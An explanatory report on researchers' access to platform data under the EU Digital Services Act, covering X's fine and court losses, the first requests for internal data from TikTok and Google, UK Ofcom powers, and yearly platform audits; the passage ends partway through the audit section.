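Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to let qualified researchers use their publicly visible data. This duty began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, a few months after the company closed Twitter's free research interface. In December 2025, X became the first company the European Commission fined under the DSA, and a third of the €120 million fine was for obstructing researchers. In February 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to open its data to a research group that had sued the company.

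### Who qualifies, and for which data

The platform itself, rather than a national coordinator, decides on requests for public data. It must grant access "without undue delay" to researchers who meet four conditions:

- they are independent of commercial interests;
- they disclose who funds the research;
- they can keep the data secure and protect personal information;
- they show that they need the data for the period requested, and that the results will help to detect or explain systemic risks in the EU.

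Researchers who receive public data may use it only for research that contributes to this purpose. Unlike researchers who receive internal data, they don't have to belong to a research organisation or publish their results. A freelance researcher can therefore qualify, and a team can test an idea on public data before requesting internal data.

Public data means data that is "publicly accessible" in the platform's online interface, in real time where technically possible. Recital 98 of the DSA's explanatory preamble gives examples such as counts of views, reactions, shares and comments on posts from public pages and public figures. X argued that the recital's phrase "aggregated interactions" limited the right to summary figures. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejects this reading because the recital only gives examples, and the data need only be visible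 to the public on the platform. X's own interface omitted some data that users could see, including some from job listings and from the groups that X calls Communities.

### What X offered researchers

After X closed the free academic programme in spring 2023, researchers had to buy the same access as commercial customers.

| Type of access | Price per month | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's academic programme (closed) | Free | 10 million |
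| X Free | Free | None |
| X Basic | About $100 | 10,000 |
| X Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| X Enterprise | From $42,000 | By arrangement |

One survey of researchers documented more than 100 projects that stopped between April and November 2023. Some must have stopped before X's legal duty began in August, so the figure reflects the closure of the free programme more than the breach. X later said that researchers could have asked for free access through a general email address for questions about EU rules, but it had not told them this, and nobody applied that way.

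X introduced an application form in November 2023, after the Commission had asked how it was complying. Successful applicants got free Pro access for about six months, with a tenth of the old monthly allowance. X approved no one until 26 January 2024. The company told the Commission that three employees handled the applications alongside other duties. They sometimes took more than a month to answer applicants, who had two weeks to reply.

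By 8 May 2024 X had approved 12 applications and rejected 243, an approval rate of 4.7%. A low rate doesn't prove a breach, because many applications may have been poor. X rejected some for giving too little detail, and the Commission did not object to that ground. Its main concern was a standard sentence in 123 of the rejections, about half, which told applicants that their proposed use of the data did not appear to be "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU.

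### The dispute over "solely"

X argued that every use of the data must directly and exclusively advance the understanding of systemic risks in the EU. It also expected applicants to show a link between the problem they were studying and X's own systems, such as its ranking. The European Commission disagreed, reading the word "solely" in the DSA to rule out using the data for something other than research, such as training a commercial AI model, while the research itself need only contribute to understanding those risks. Systemic risks under the DSA can also arise from how people use a service, so a study of a disinformation campaign qualifies even if it does not examine the ranking system.

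The Commission obtained X's internal notes on four rejections. One project had EU funding and had already received public data from other platforms, but X's staff wrote that it did not focus on "misinformation around any systemic risk in the EU". Another team had shown early findings to X's engineers, who confirmed in writing that the project was robust and useful. In a third case, X's staff recorded no reason before sending the standard rejection.

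The narrow reading affected successful applicants too. One told the Commission that they had designed their request to be impossible for X to reject. X still asked them three times to confirm that the project would study election misinformation and not misinformation more broadly.

X objected that the four cases were not representative because the Commission had picked them for reasoning that looked especially weak. This is a fair objection to estimating an error rate from them, and the Commission did not establish how many of the 243 rejected applicants qualified. But X went on to defend its narrow reading, which makes it hard to dismiss the rejections as slips by individual employees. The Commission also listed 12 rejections that it considered unjustified, and X had approved 12 applications. Even if those rejections were X's only mistakes, it had turned away half of the applicants who qualified.

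### Cost, affiliation, location and scraping

X's general defence was that it could not know exactly what the law required until the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules supplementing the DSA. The Commission answered that the delegated act covers internal data, whereas Article 40(12) applies directly. It added that X had almost two decades of experience giving researchers public data.

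X argued that researchers commonly pay for data and that some grants cover the cost. The Commission held that platforms "shall give" access, meaning without charge. Even if the law allowed a fee, it could cover only the cost of providing the data, but X had charged researchers its commercial price. The one grant that X cited would have paid for a month and a half of Pro access.

X's internal guidance told staff to reject applicants without a suitable affiliation. X said it had never rejected anyone for this reason, and argued that the DSA's mention of non-profit bodies shows that lawmakers meant to exclude unaffiliated people. But the DSA covers researchers "including those affiliated to" such bodies. The Commission concluded that platforms may not refuse a qualified researcher for lack of an affiliation, and that it could act against an unlawful policy before X applied it.

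X also rejected at least two applicants, one after four months of questions, because their institutions were outside the EU. It cited the risks of sending personal data abroad. The Commission replied that the risks under study must be in the EU, but the researcher can be anywhere. X must make sure any transfer complies with data protection law, and it already sells the same data to customers outside the EU.

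X's terms of service forbid scraping without its written consent. X defended the ban by arguing that the DSA gives researchers controlled access but no right to scrape, and that scraping strains its servers, helps fake accounts spread and costs it sales. It added that researchers could always ask for permission, and that none had.

The Commission relied on recital 98, under which platforms "should not prevent" qualified researchers from using public data. A ban in the terms of service prevents this. Making researchers ask first also causes undue delay, since they can collect the data without X's help. The exemption covers only qualified researchers, so X can still use technical checks to stop other scrapers. According to the Commission, researchers need to scrape to test how X's ranking and advertising systems react to different users, and to check the data that X's interface supplies.

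According to Marsh and Seiling's *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026), a qualified researcher can start scraping without permission, but X may detect and block the script, and the researcher would then have to prove that they qualify. Researchers who misjudge their eligibility would not be exempt from X's terms. The exemption matters even to researchers whom X would never sue, because university ethics boards are reluctant to approve projects that break a platform's terms.

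This is probably the part of the decision most open to challenge. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties on their own, and Article 40(12) does not mention scraping. The Commission responds that a platform does not give access to public data if its contract forbids people to collect it.

The Commission set aside its objections to the design of X's form and to the form's questions about funding, and according to Marsh and Seiling it found no breach in the length of access. It fined X €40 million for the failures on researcher access, €45 million for misleading users with its paid blue checkmark and €35 million for an inadequate advertising archive. The total was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). The Commission counted the DSA's newness in X's favour when it set the amounts.

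### Democracy Reporting International v. X

The decision came 27 months after X's duty began, and a fine does not give researchers any data. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies online debate around elections, went to court instead. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German association that brings test cases on civil rights, supported DRI.

DRI's first case concerned the German federal election of February 2025. According to GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference*, the Berlin Regional Court initially ordered X to provide access to its public data until shortly after the vote. DRI then asked the court to impose a penalty payment. X filed an objection and asked for several judges to step aside, and the court granted the request for one of them. Meanwhile, the election passed and DRI's time-limited request expired, leaving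 only the question of who should pay the costs.

DRI lost because the court found that it had waited too long to sue. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that German courts generally expect anyone seeking an urgent order to act within a month or two of learning of the problem. DRI and GFF staff wrote the paper, so it gives the winning side's account of what followed.

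DRI wanted to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference in the Hungarian election of April 2026. It set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same regional court ruled that German courts had no jurisdiction, although the court had accepted jurisdiction in the first case. DRI appealed to the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court.

Under EU rules, a claimant must normally sue a company in the country where it has its seat, which for X is Ireland. Litigation there is expensive, and a research project that lost could face a large bill. But the victim of a tort, a wrongful act other than a breach of contract, can also sue where the harm occurred. The appeal court treated X's refusal to provide data as a tort, so DRI could sue in Berlin.

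On 17 February 2026 the court ordered X to give DRI access through its interface until 30 June, without quotas. It rejected X's objections to DRI's application:

| X's argument | The court's reply |
|---|---|
| Only individuals can be researchers, not organisations | The DSA does not restrict the term to individuals, and other parts of Article 40 point to both |
| DRI is "an activist organization with political objectives" | This does not disqualify it |
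| DRI's data protection measures are inadequate | DRI had explained who would see the data and how it would secure them, and X had not identified a specific fault |

The court also found that DRI's research concerned systemic risks to elections, and that its request for six months of public data around the vote was proportionate. X's lawyers had argued that the research was itself election interference.

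The most important part of the ruling is that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right of their own, which they can enforce in court. If it only imposed a duty that the Commission supervises, a rejected researcher could only complain and wait, as researchers did with X for more than two years. DRI won its order about eight weeks before the Hungarian vote. Days before the ruling, Marsh and Seiling noted that the Commission's decision left it unclear how a researcher should challenge an unfounded refusal. *Data access under the DSA*, published by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, describes the judgment as final and as opening German courts to researchers based in Germany.

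Other courts may still disagree, because German judges are not strictly bound by higher courts' decisions in other cases and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere in the EU. The ruling also leaves open, as Alvarado Rincón and colleagues acknowledge, exactly which data count as public, how long a delay is "undue" and what researchers can do if the data they receive are faulty. Most research teams also lack the support DRI had from a litigation group and a commercial law firm.

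### The action plan and the appeal

X announced on 20 February 2026 that it was appealing against the fine. It called the Commission's investigation incomplete and superficial, according to Proto Thema's *To Χ ασκεί έφεση κατά του προστίμου των 120 εκατομμυρίων ευρώ*. The case is before the EU's General Court. X still had to produce an action plan within 90 working days of receiving the decision or risk daily penalties.

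Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies* that the Commission found X's first proposals inadequate and accepted a revised plan on 15 July 2026. X promised to state in its terms of service that the contract does not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. It also promised to process applications faster, without excluding eligible researchers "in error", and to provide free access to its interface in appropriate volumes.

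Samuel doubts that these promises will be enough. The public does not know what the new vetting process looks like, and the phrase "in error" implies that past rejections were honest mistakes. In a tracker where researchers submit their correspondence, no one who applied to X had received direct access. People with a complaint are more likely to contribute to it, and X had approved 12 applications by May 2024, so the tracker probably makes X look worse than it was. Samuel proposes that researchers test the new process by applying and recording what happens.

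A successful appeal could also weaken the obligations behind the plan. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends outside research on platforms, has asked the court for permission to intervene.

### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

During 2024 the European Commission also opened proceedings against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu over access to public data. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had breached Article 40(12). It said their application procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can reply or offer changes before the Commission decides. In X's case, the decision came 17 months after the preliminary findings.

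X had denied nearly all applicants access. At Meta and TikTok, the dispute is also about what data researchers receive once they have access, including gaps like those Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found in TikTok's interface.

AliExpress, the online marketplace, settled this part of its case by offering commitments, including on researchers' access to public data. The Commission made them binding in June 2025 without finding that AliExpress had broken the law on data access, but it can fine the company for breaking its commitments.

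### The American objections

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the X decision by subpoena and published a partly redacted copy on 28 January 2026, calling it the EU's "full secret censorship decision". The Commission had to publish a version anyway and later did, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. Marsh and Seiling point out that the data at issue were available to anyone willing to pay X $5,000 a month.

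This decision concerns a misleading checkmark, an advertising archive and access to public posts. It did not order X to remove anything, so the censorship charge does not fit. Critics have a stronger case against the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks, because a platform may meet that duty by showing some lawful posts to fewer people. But that argument does not justify stopping researchers from studying posts that are already public.

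The dispute has also affected individuals. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies social media. The Commission condemned the bans. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House committee also published the names of European disinformation researchers, including some associated with DRI.

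On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's appeal at the General Court. The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and was enforcing them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

US federal law gives researchers no equivalent right to platform data, so they need a company's consent or risk a lawsuit. X sued CCDH in California in July 2023, after the group published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had scraped its pages in breach of its terms and had used someone else's login to a commercial service that analyses X data. It sought compensation for the advertising it said it had lost.

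Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". His ruling protected CCDH's freedom to publish criticism, but it did not entitle the group to any data or establish a general right to scrape. Under the Commission's reading of Article 40(12), X could not enforce its scraping ban against a qualified researcher.

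## The first European requests for platforms' internal data

The court order that Democracy Reporting International won against X covers public posts. Researchers who want internal data, such as who saw a post or how the ranking system scored it, need a national coordinator's approval under Article 40(4) of the DSA.

Lawmakers meant the European procedure for requesting platforms' internal data to start on 17 February 2024. For *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (2025), researchers sent 27 test requests across the member states that year and got no meaningful data. One authority refused to consider requests that were not in its national language. The Commission's detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. Researchers had filed 49 applications by 19 May 2026, and four months later no national coordinator had approved any of them.

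### What researchers can request

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, gives examples of the data that researchers may request:

- what individual users saw and how they responded, with their profiles and networks of contacts;
- the data a company uses to personalise recommendations;
- advertising prices and data on how advertisers target people;
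- the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different groups;
- records of content moderation, including archives of moderated posts and logs of changes to the moderation system;
- prices and quantities of goods sold through a marketplace.

Together, the first, second and fourth items would be enough to determine whether a video feed shows more self-harm content to 14-year-olds than to adults, and whether the ranking causes the difference.

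Outsiders do not know what data a company stores, so each company must publish a data catalogue. It describes the data that researchers can request, their structure, and a suggested form of access for each kind. The company should update the catalogue to reflect the risks it finds in its yearly assessments. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data it does not list.

### From application to access

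Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission, with a separate application for each platform. They can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which writes an initial assessment, or directly to the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. In both cases, the coordinator in the company's country decides.

According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, each researcher must show that they:

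1. belong to a research organisation;
2. are independent of commercial interests;
3. have disclosed the project's funding;
4. can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data;
5. need these data for the period requested, and are not asking for more than the research requires;
6. will contribute to the understanding of systemic risks in the EU and of measures against them;
7. will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

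If the application passes, the coordinator sends the company a "reasoned request", which states what the company must provide, in what form and between which dates. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. Article 40(5) allows this only if the company does not have access to the data, or if providing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. The company must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

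The coordinator has to examine these claims. If a company says it lacks the data, the coordinator asks whether the data never existed or whether something such as encryption blocks access, and whether the obstacle is permanent. If the company claims a security risk, the coordinator considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the planned safeguards reduce that risk. Commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions on access, but not an automatic refusal. For example, if a company objects that its ranking scores would help competitors copy its system, the coordinator could keep the scores in the request and require the researcher to analyse them on a secure server.

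A company that disagrees with the coordinator's answer can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and if the two sides do not reach an agreement, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
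| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Mediate | Both | At most 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, the process would take nearly eight months, not counting any court case. The Irish law firm Matheson expects that a company that disputes a researcher's right to any data at all may have to challenge the request under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which sets short deadlines for appeals.

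The coordinator also decides how the researcher gets the data. The company may send them through an interface or place them in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that the data do not leave. In such an environment, each researcher logs in under their own identity, the operator records what they do, and the system must have enough computing power for the project. The company must supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and change logs. It may not add its own rules on storing, refreshing or deleting data unless the reasoned request includes them. TikTok, for example, could not impose its research interface's 30-day refresh rule on a vetted researcher on its own initiative.

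### TikTok and the Romanian election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little previous support, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. The constitutional court annulled the vote. Catalina Goanta, a legal scholar, and Anda Iamnitchi, a computer scientist, study how people make money from political content, such as influencers who do not disclose that a campaign has paid them. They suspected that undisclosed payments and money earned from political live streams had helped some candidates reach more voters.

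Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don't succeed* describes what happened to their request for TikTok's data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Some of the data they wanted, such as all posts with a given hashtag or from particular accounts, were public but hard to obtain through TikTok's research interface. Other data were internal, including posts that users had reported, records of videos reshared outside TikTok, and the guidelines TikTok's staff use to enforce its rules. Iamnitchi believes the data might have let the team identify who created the pro-Georgescu content and who profited from it, according to WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

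The team applied through the Dutch coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán, which decides because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It found that they had failed five of the seven criteria:

- They had not proved their status as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, which accepts only English and Irish.
- They had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
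- They had not sufficiently proved that they could keep the data secure and confidential.
- They had not adequately justified the data and the time frames they requested.
- They had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The two remaining criteria are funding and the purpose of the research, so the regulator seems to have accepted that paid political content in an election is a matter of systemic risk. X had rejected many applications for public data on that point. The five failures, as the applicants describe them, all concern missing proof or explanation, which a new application could supply.

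These applicants were unusually well prepared. Two had taken part in the 18-month pilot, supported by the European Research Council, in which researchers discussed the procedure with the Commission and national coordinators. For *The Great Data Standoff* (2026), a group including Goanta and Iamnitchi had identified which TikTok data researchers could get from the platform's documentation, its research interface and users' donations. The applicants' security plans followed practices that had satisfied funders.

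Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application. Companies can challenge the regulator's decision in court, so the regulator needs stronger proof than a panel of academics would. The whole procedure took place under Irish law, although the two researchers had assumed that Dutch administrative law would cover an application filed in the Netherlands. The Dutch coordinator gave only a non-binding opinion.

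Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities that work together may need contracts with one another that settle who is liable for a data breach. Goanta and Iamnitchi also think they applied too early, before the regulators had issued much guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported new Irish guidance for applicants on 20 February, the day after the rejection.

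Even after a request is approved, researchers may be unable to share very sensitive data with anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers, so others could not check the findings. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such work may need new forms of review and publication.

### Google's AI Overviews and visits to news sites

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. In the week the new rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated systems, asked for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that losing these visits would leave news organisations unable to pay for reliable reporting, threatening freedom of information and media pluralism.

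AlgorithmWatch had already found the feature hard to monitor from outside. Google said it would not show AI Overviews for news or political topics, but in September 2025 AlgorithmWatch easily obtained them for searches about the German government. Several of the summaries named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. The summaries later became rarer for political searches, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint from the group and others to the German coordinator.

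Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, said in a press release that companies had continually asked the organisation to trust their data on risk assessments, and that the new rules might let it see those data. AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the German coordinator, but the Irish coordinator makes the final decision because Google has its EU base in Ireland. No coordinator had approved any request under Article 40(4) by mid-September 2026, so Google had not delivered any data under this one. There has been no public sign of a decision since.

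In the meantime, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University worked without Google's internal data to study how AI Overviews affect clicks. They report in *How To Preserve the Online Information Ecosystem* that, in their field experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links to other websites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. Links inside the summaries made up only about 8% of clicks, and users did not find the search results any better with the summaries than without them.

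The result matters in competition cases. In September 2025 a US judge, Amit Mehta, refused to order Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI products because no publisher had testified. Radsch (2026) points out in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the experiment came too late for that case but in time for investigations in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India.

Agarwal and Sen's figures cover websites in general, so AlgorithmWatch's question about news sites remains open. Google's totals would help, but they would not be enough to show that the summaries reduce clicks. People who ask simple factual questions may click less even without a summary. If Google shows AI Overviews mostly for such questions, comparing searches with and without them would exaggerate the effect. Results of an A/B test in which Google withheld the summaries from randomly chosen users would avoid this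 problem, and the Commission names such results among the data that researchers may request.

Two measures under other laws give publishers and Google's rivals, but not researchers, access to search data. In early December 2026, Google began giving publishers data on clicks from its AI search features, under an order from the UK's competition authority. The figures lack context such as the search terms and the position of the link, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. A decision of 16 July 2026, described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search.

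### Forty-nine applications, no approvals

The Commission reported a total of 49 requests after meeting the companies and coordinators on 19 May 2026. Most applicants wanted data from social media platforms, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). No researcher had obtained access at that point, according to Victor Alamercery, who works on DSA cases at the Commission (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

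At a conference in Hamburg on 16 September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that coordinators go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approving an application, and that none had yet been approved. Bruns (2026) recorded the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. By then the 80 working days had run out for all 49 applications in the May total, so each must have been rejected or withdrawn, or have gone beyond the normal time limit.

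The companies have not refused anything under this procedure either, because coordinators send them requests only after an approval, and none has been given. The two grounds for changes, the mediation and the Irish appeals were therefore all untested in September. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, who study political communication and platform data, emphasise that a company cannot simply refuse a reasoned request, but they also expect fierce legal battles.

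### Asking for data that outsiders have not seen

Applicants must describe the data they want precisely and justify every part of the request. The platforms' data catalogues should make this possible, but Klinger and colleagues found that only a few companies offered meaningful information, and Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. The journalists who studied Rotterdam's welfare model had a list of its 315 variables, but a researcher who wants the signals TikTok uses to rank political videos has to guess which ones it stores and under what names.

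Researchers can reduce the guesswork by consulting earlier studies, privacy policies and court documents. Weller also recommended work by Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platforms' safety teams. Allen has mapped the kinds of data that companies hold internally. A company may still say that the data do not exist. According to Tech Policy Press, neither the researcher nor the coordinator can do much to verify this, since the catalogues need not be complete.

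The law also leaves the word "data" undefined. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that companies take it to mean only anonymised totals in ready-made datasets. This reading would exclude TikTok's enforcement guidelines, which Goanta and Iamnitchi requested, and would rule out much qualitative research, for which a moderator's instructions or a chain of internal decisions may be the most useful evidence. Seiling and colleagues' policy paper for the Weizenbaum Institute counts internal documentation among the data that researchers can request, and Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue for a broad reading of the access provisions. The Commission's examples support them at least in part, since they include individual viewing histories, which are not totals, and logs of changes to moderation systems, which are a kind of internal document.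 The question will probably remain unsettled until a company contests a request.

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, does most of the work. It expects so many applications that it encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinators, but it still has to make the final decision on each one. Its workload is also growing. According to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), Ireland became responsible for ChatGPT when the Commission brought the number of very large services to 28 in August 2026, while the Netherlands took on Reddit and Roblox. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that weak applications, including their own, take up space in the queue. Klinger and colleagues still urge researchers not to wait for others to go first, because regulators need strong cases to defend in court.

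Klinger and colleagues also see a trap in the funding rules, because applicants must secure funding first, while funders usually want to know that the data will be available. The Commission's rules seem less strict. Applicants must disclose their funding, but they may state that a funder is still evaluating their proposal. Still, a funder may hesitate to support a project that depends on a procedure that has produced no approvals.

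Even a successful applicant will receive data that the company produced. Facebook's link dataset omitted about half of its US users for two years before an outside researcher noticed. At a meeting in Paris on 17 November 2026, Alamercery acknowledged that researchers will need to compare the data with other sources, such as advertising archives, transparency reports and court documents, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. The Commission's public database of more than 45 billion moderation decisions may help, but platforms supply those records too, so a match between the two would be weak evidence that either is complete.

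Test accounts would provide a more independent check. A researcher could record every video that TikTok served to 20 test accounts, include those accounts in the request for viewing logs, and see whether the logs list the same videos. This would work only if the coordinator's terms let the researcher identify the test accounts after the company has removed names and account numbers from the data, so the researcher would need to ask for this in advance.

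### The case for strict vetting

Platforms' internal data can be extremely private. A person's viewing history may reveal their politics, religion, sexuality or state of mind, and unlike data donors, the people in a platform's logs have not agreed to take part in a study. Cambridge Analytica obtained its Facebook data from a university researcher who had collected it through a personality quiz. Klinger and colleagues describe researchers' past handling of platform data as often sloppy, and welcome the duty to document security measures.

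Goanta and Iamnitchi defend the high standard even though they failed to meet it. They write that they might contest it as researchers, but that as citizens they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards. The standard also has a tactical benefit, because companies have fought the DSA's other access rules in court and could easily win a first case against a badly documented approval.

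The platforms' own objections are less persuasive. While the rules were being drafted, they argued that researchers could not be trusted with such sensitive data, but as Weller noted, the platforms regularly sell data to paying customers.

Strictness also matters more for some criteria than for others. Demanding proof that a university can keep viewing histories secure protects the people in the data. A missing translation of an employment document puts nobody at risk, and the regulator can deal with it without rejecting the application, because the Irish *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, allows it to demand more information before it decides. Secure processing environments can lower the risk further by preventing researchers from taking the data away and losing it, but someone could still misuse what they see on the screen.

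On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a public call for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The call runs until 22 January 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists subjects such as complaint handling, content reporting and codes of conduct. Researchers' access is not on that list, but the Commission has invited academics to respond. By November 2027 the procedure for researchers' access will be two years old. Unless the first approvals come quickly, the evaluators will have applications and rejections to examine but few, if any, published studies.

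### In Britain, data for the regulator only

The UK has left the EU, so its researchers cannot use the DSA to study risks in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, the power to demand information from platforms. Meta, TikTok and X challenged such demands, calling them the most burdensome they had received and saying the data would cost millions of pounds to collect. On 30 October 2026 the High Court ruled for Ofcom. It found that the companies had not sufficiently explained why the demands were onerous, according to LBC's *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*.

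The companies must now provide figures on user activity by age group, moderated content and accounts, appeals, user reports, and how many users, including children, saw content before or after the company acted on it. With these, Ofcom could calculate something close to the exposure rate for teenagers that outsiders have tried to estimate with test accounts. But the exposure figures cover only content that a company has moderated, so a platform that misses self-harm videos could look safer than one that catches them.

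Ofcom wants the data to review its codes of practice and check that companies meet their legal duties. Researchers cannot use the same power. A 2025 law lets ministers create an access scheme for them, but none is in operation. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check independently whether new protections for teenagers work. Meta has agreed, subject to a court's approval, to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for teenagers in the United States, and the British government expects similar measures for the UK.

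British academics can apply under Article 40(4), but only to study risks within the EU. A team in Manchester could request data on what TikTok shows to teenagers in Dublin, but it has no equivalent right to data on teenagers in Manchester.

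## The yearly audits of very large platforms in Europe

By September 2026 no researcher had received internal data under Article 40(4) of the DSA, but auditors hired by the platforms had been working with such data for more than two years. Article 37 requires every very large platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Companies published the first reports in late 2024, and had published some of the third round by 1 December 2026.

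### What the law requires

Auditors check whether a company has met its duties under the DSA, such as assessing systemic risks, handling complaints and letting users control ranking systems. They also check whether it has kept the promises it made in voluntary codes of conduct. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 reports, found that the number of duties ranged from 32 for Bing to 87 for Zalando, an online fashion shop.

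Under the text published by the Council of the EU, an auditor may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The European Commission's 2024 regulation on these audits treats advice on internal controls as a conflict of interest, but allows a firm that audits the company's accounts to do these audits as well.

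Before the audit begins, the company must describe its internal controls, explain its algorithmic systems and hand over its benchmarks, the standards it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its computer systems, test environments, staff, premises and contractors. In principle, this includes white-box access to ranking systems.

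The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty:

- "positive" if the company complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or comments on a benchmark;
- "negative" if it did not comply.

The auditor also gives an overall opinion on compliance with the law, and a single negative conclusion makes that opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, the report must explain why.

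A company has one month to respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects any, it must give reasons and describe any other steps it has taken. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. The company may remove confidential information, or details that would endanger security or harm users, but the Commission and the national coordinator receive the full version with the reasons for the removals. These rules prevent platforms from withholding unfavorable audits, as some employers in New York did.

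### What "reasonable assurance" means

The regulation requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which it defines as high but not absolute. An auditor giving reasonable assurance states whether the company complied, while one giving limited assurance says only that they found no sign of a significant error. For example, if a platform promises to answer complaints within 72 hours, an auditor might read the procedure and interview staff to give limited assurance, but would also need to check the dates on a sample of complaints to give reasonable assurance.

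Auditors plan these checks around the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. The regulation divides this risk into inherent risk (the service breaks the rule), control risk (the company's own checks miss the problem) and detection risk (the auditor misses it too). Financial auditors commonly multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If inherent risk is 60% and control risk is 50%, the auditor's tests can miss at most 10% of problems to keep the overall risk at or below 3%. These numbers are illustrative, because the regulation sets none. A ranking system that the company keeps changing has high inherent risk, so it needs more testing than a complaints form.

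Most auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than financial accounts. Zornetta argues that reasonable assurance is practically impossible without agreed benchmarks for such complex systems. Some commenters on the draft rules had asked for limited assurance instead.

### Turning a duty on ranking systems into a test

Article 27(3) of the DSA requires platforms that offer a choice of ranking options to let users select and change their preferred option at any time, through a control that is easy to reach. The auditor has to decide what counts as proof of compliance. Solarova and colleagues compared how two accounting firms, Ernst & Young (EY) and KPMG, made this decision in the 2024 reports.

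| Service and auditor | What the auditor tried to establish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Users can easily find the control and change the setting | Confirmed |
| YouTube, EY | Recommendations change when the user changes the setting | Confirmed |
| TikTok, KPMG | The setting had the right effect throughout the audited period | Not enough evidence |

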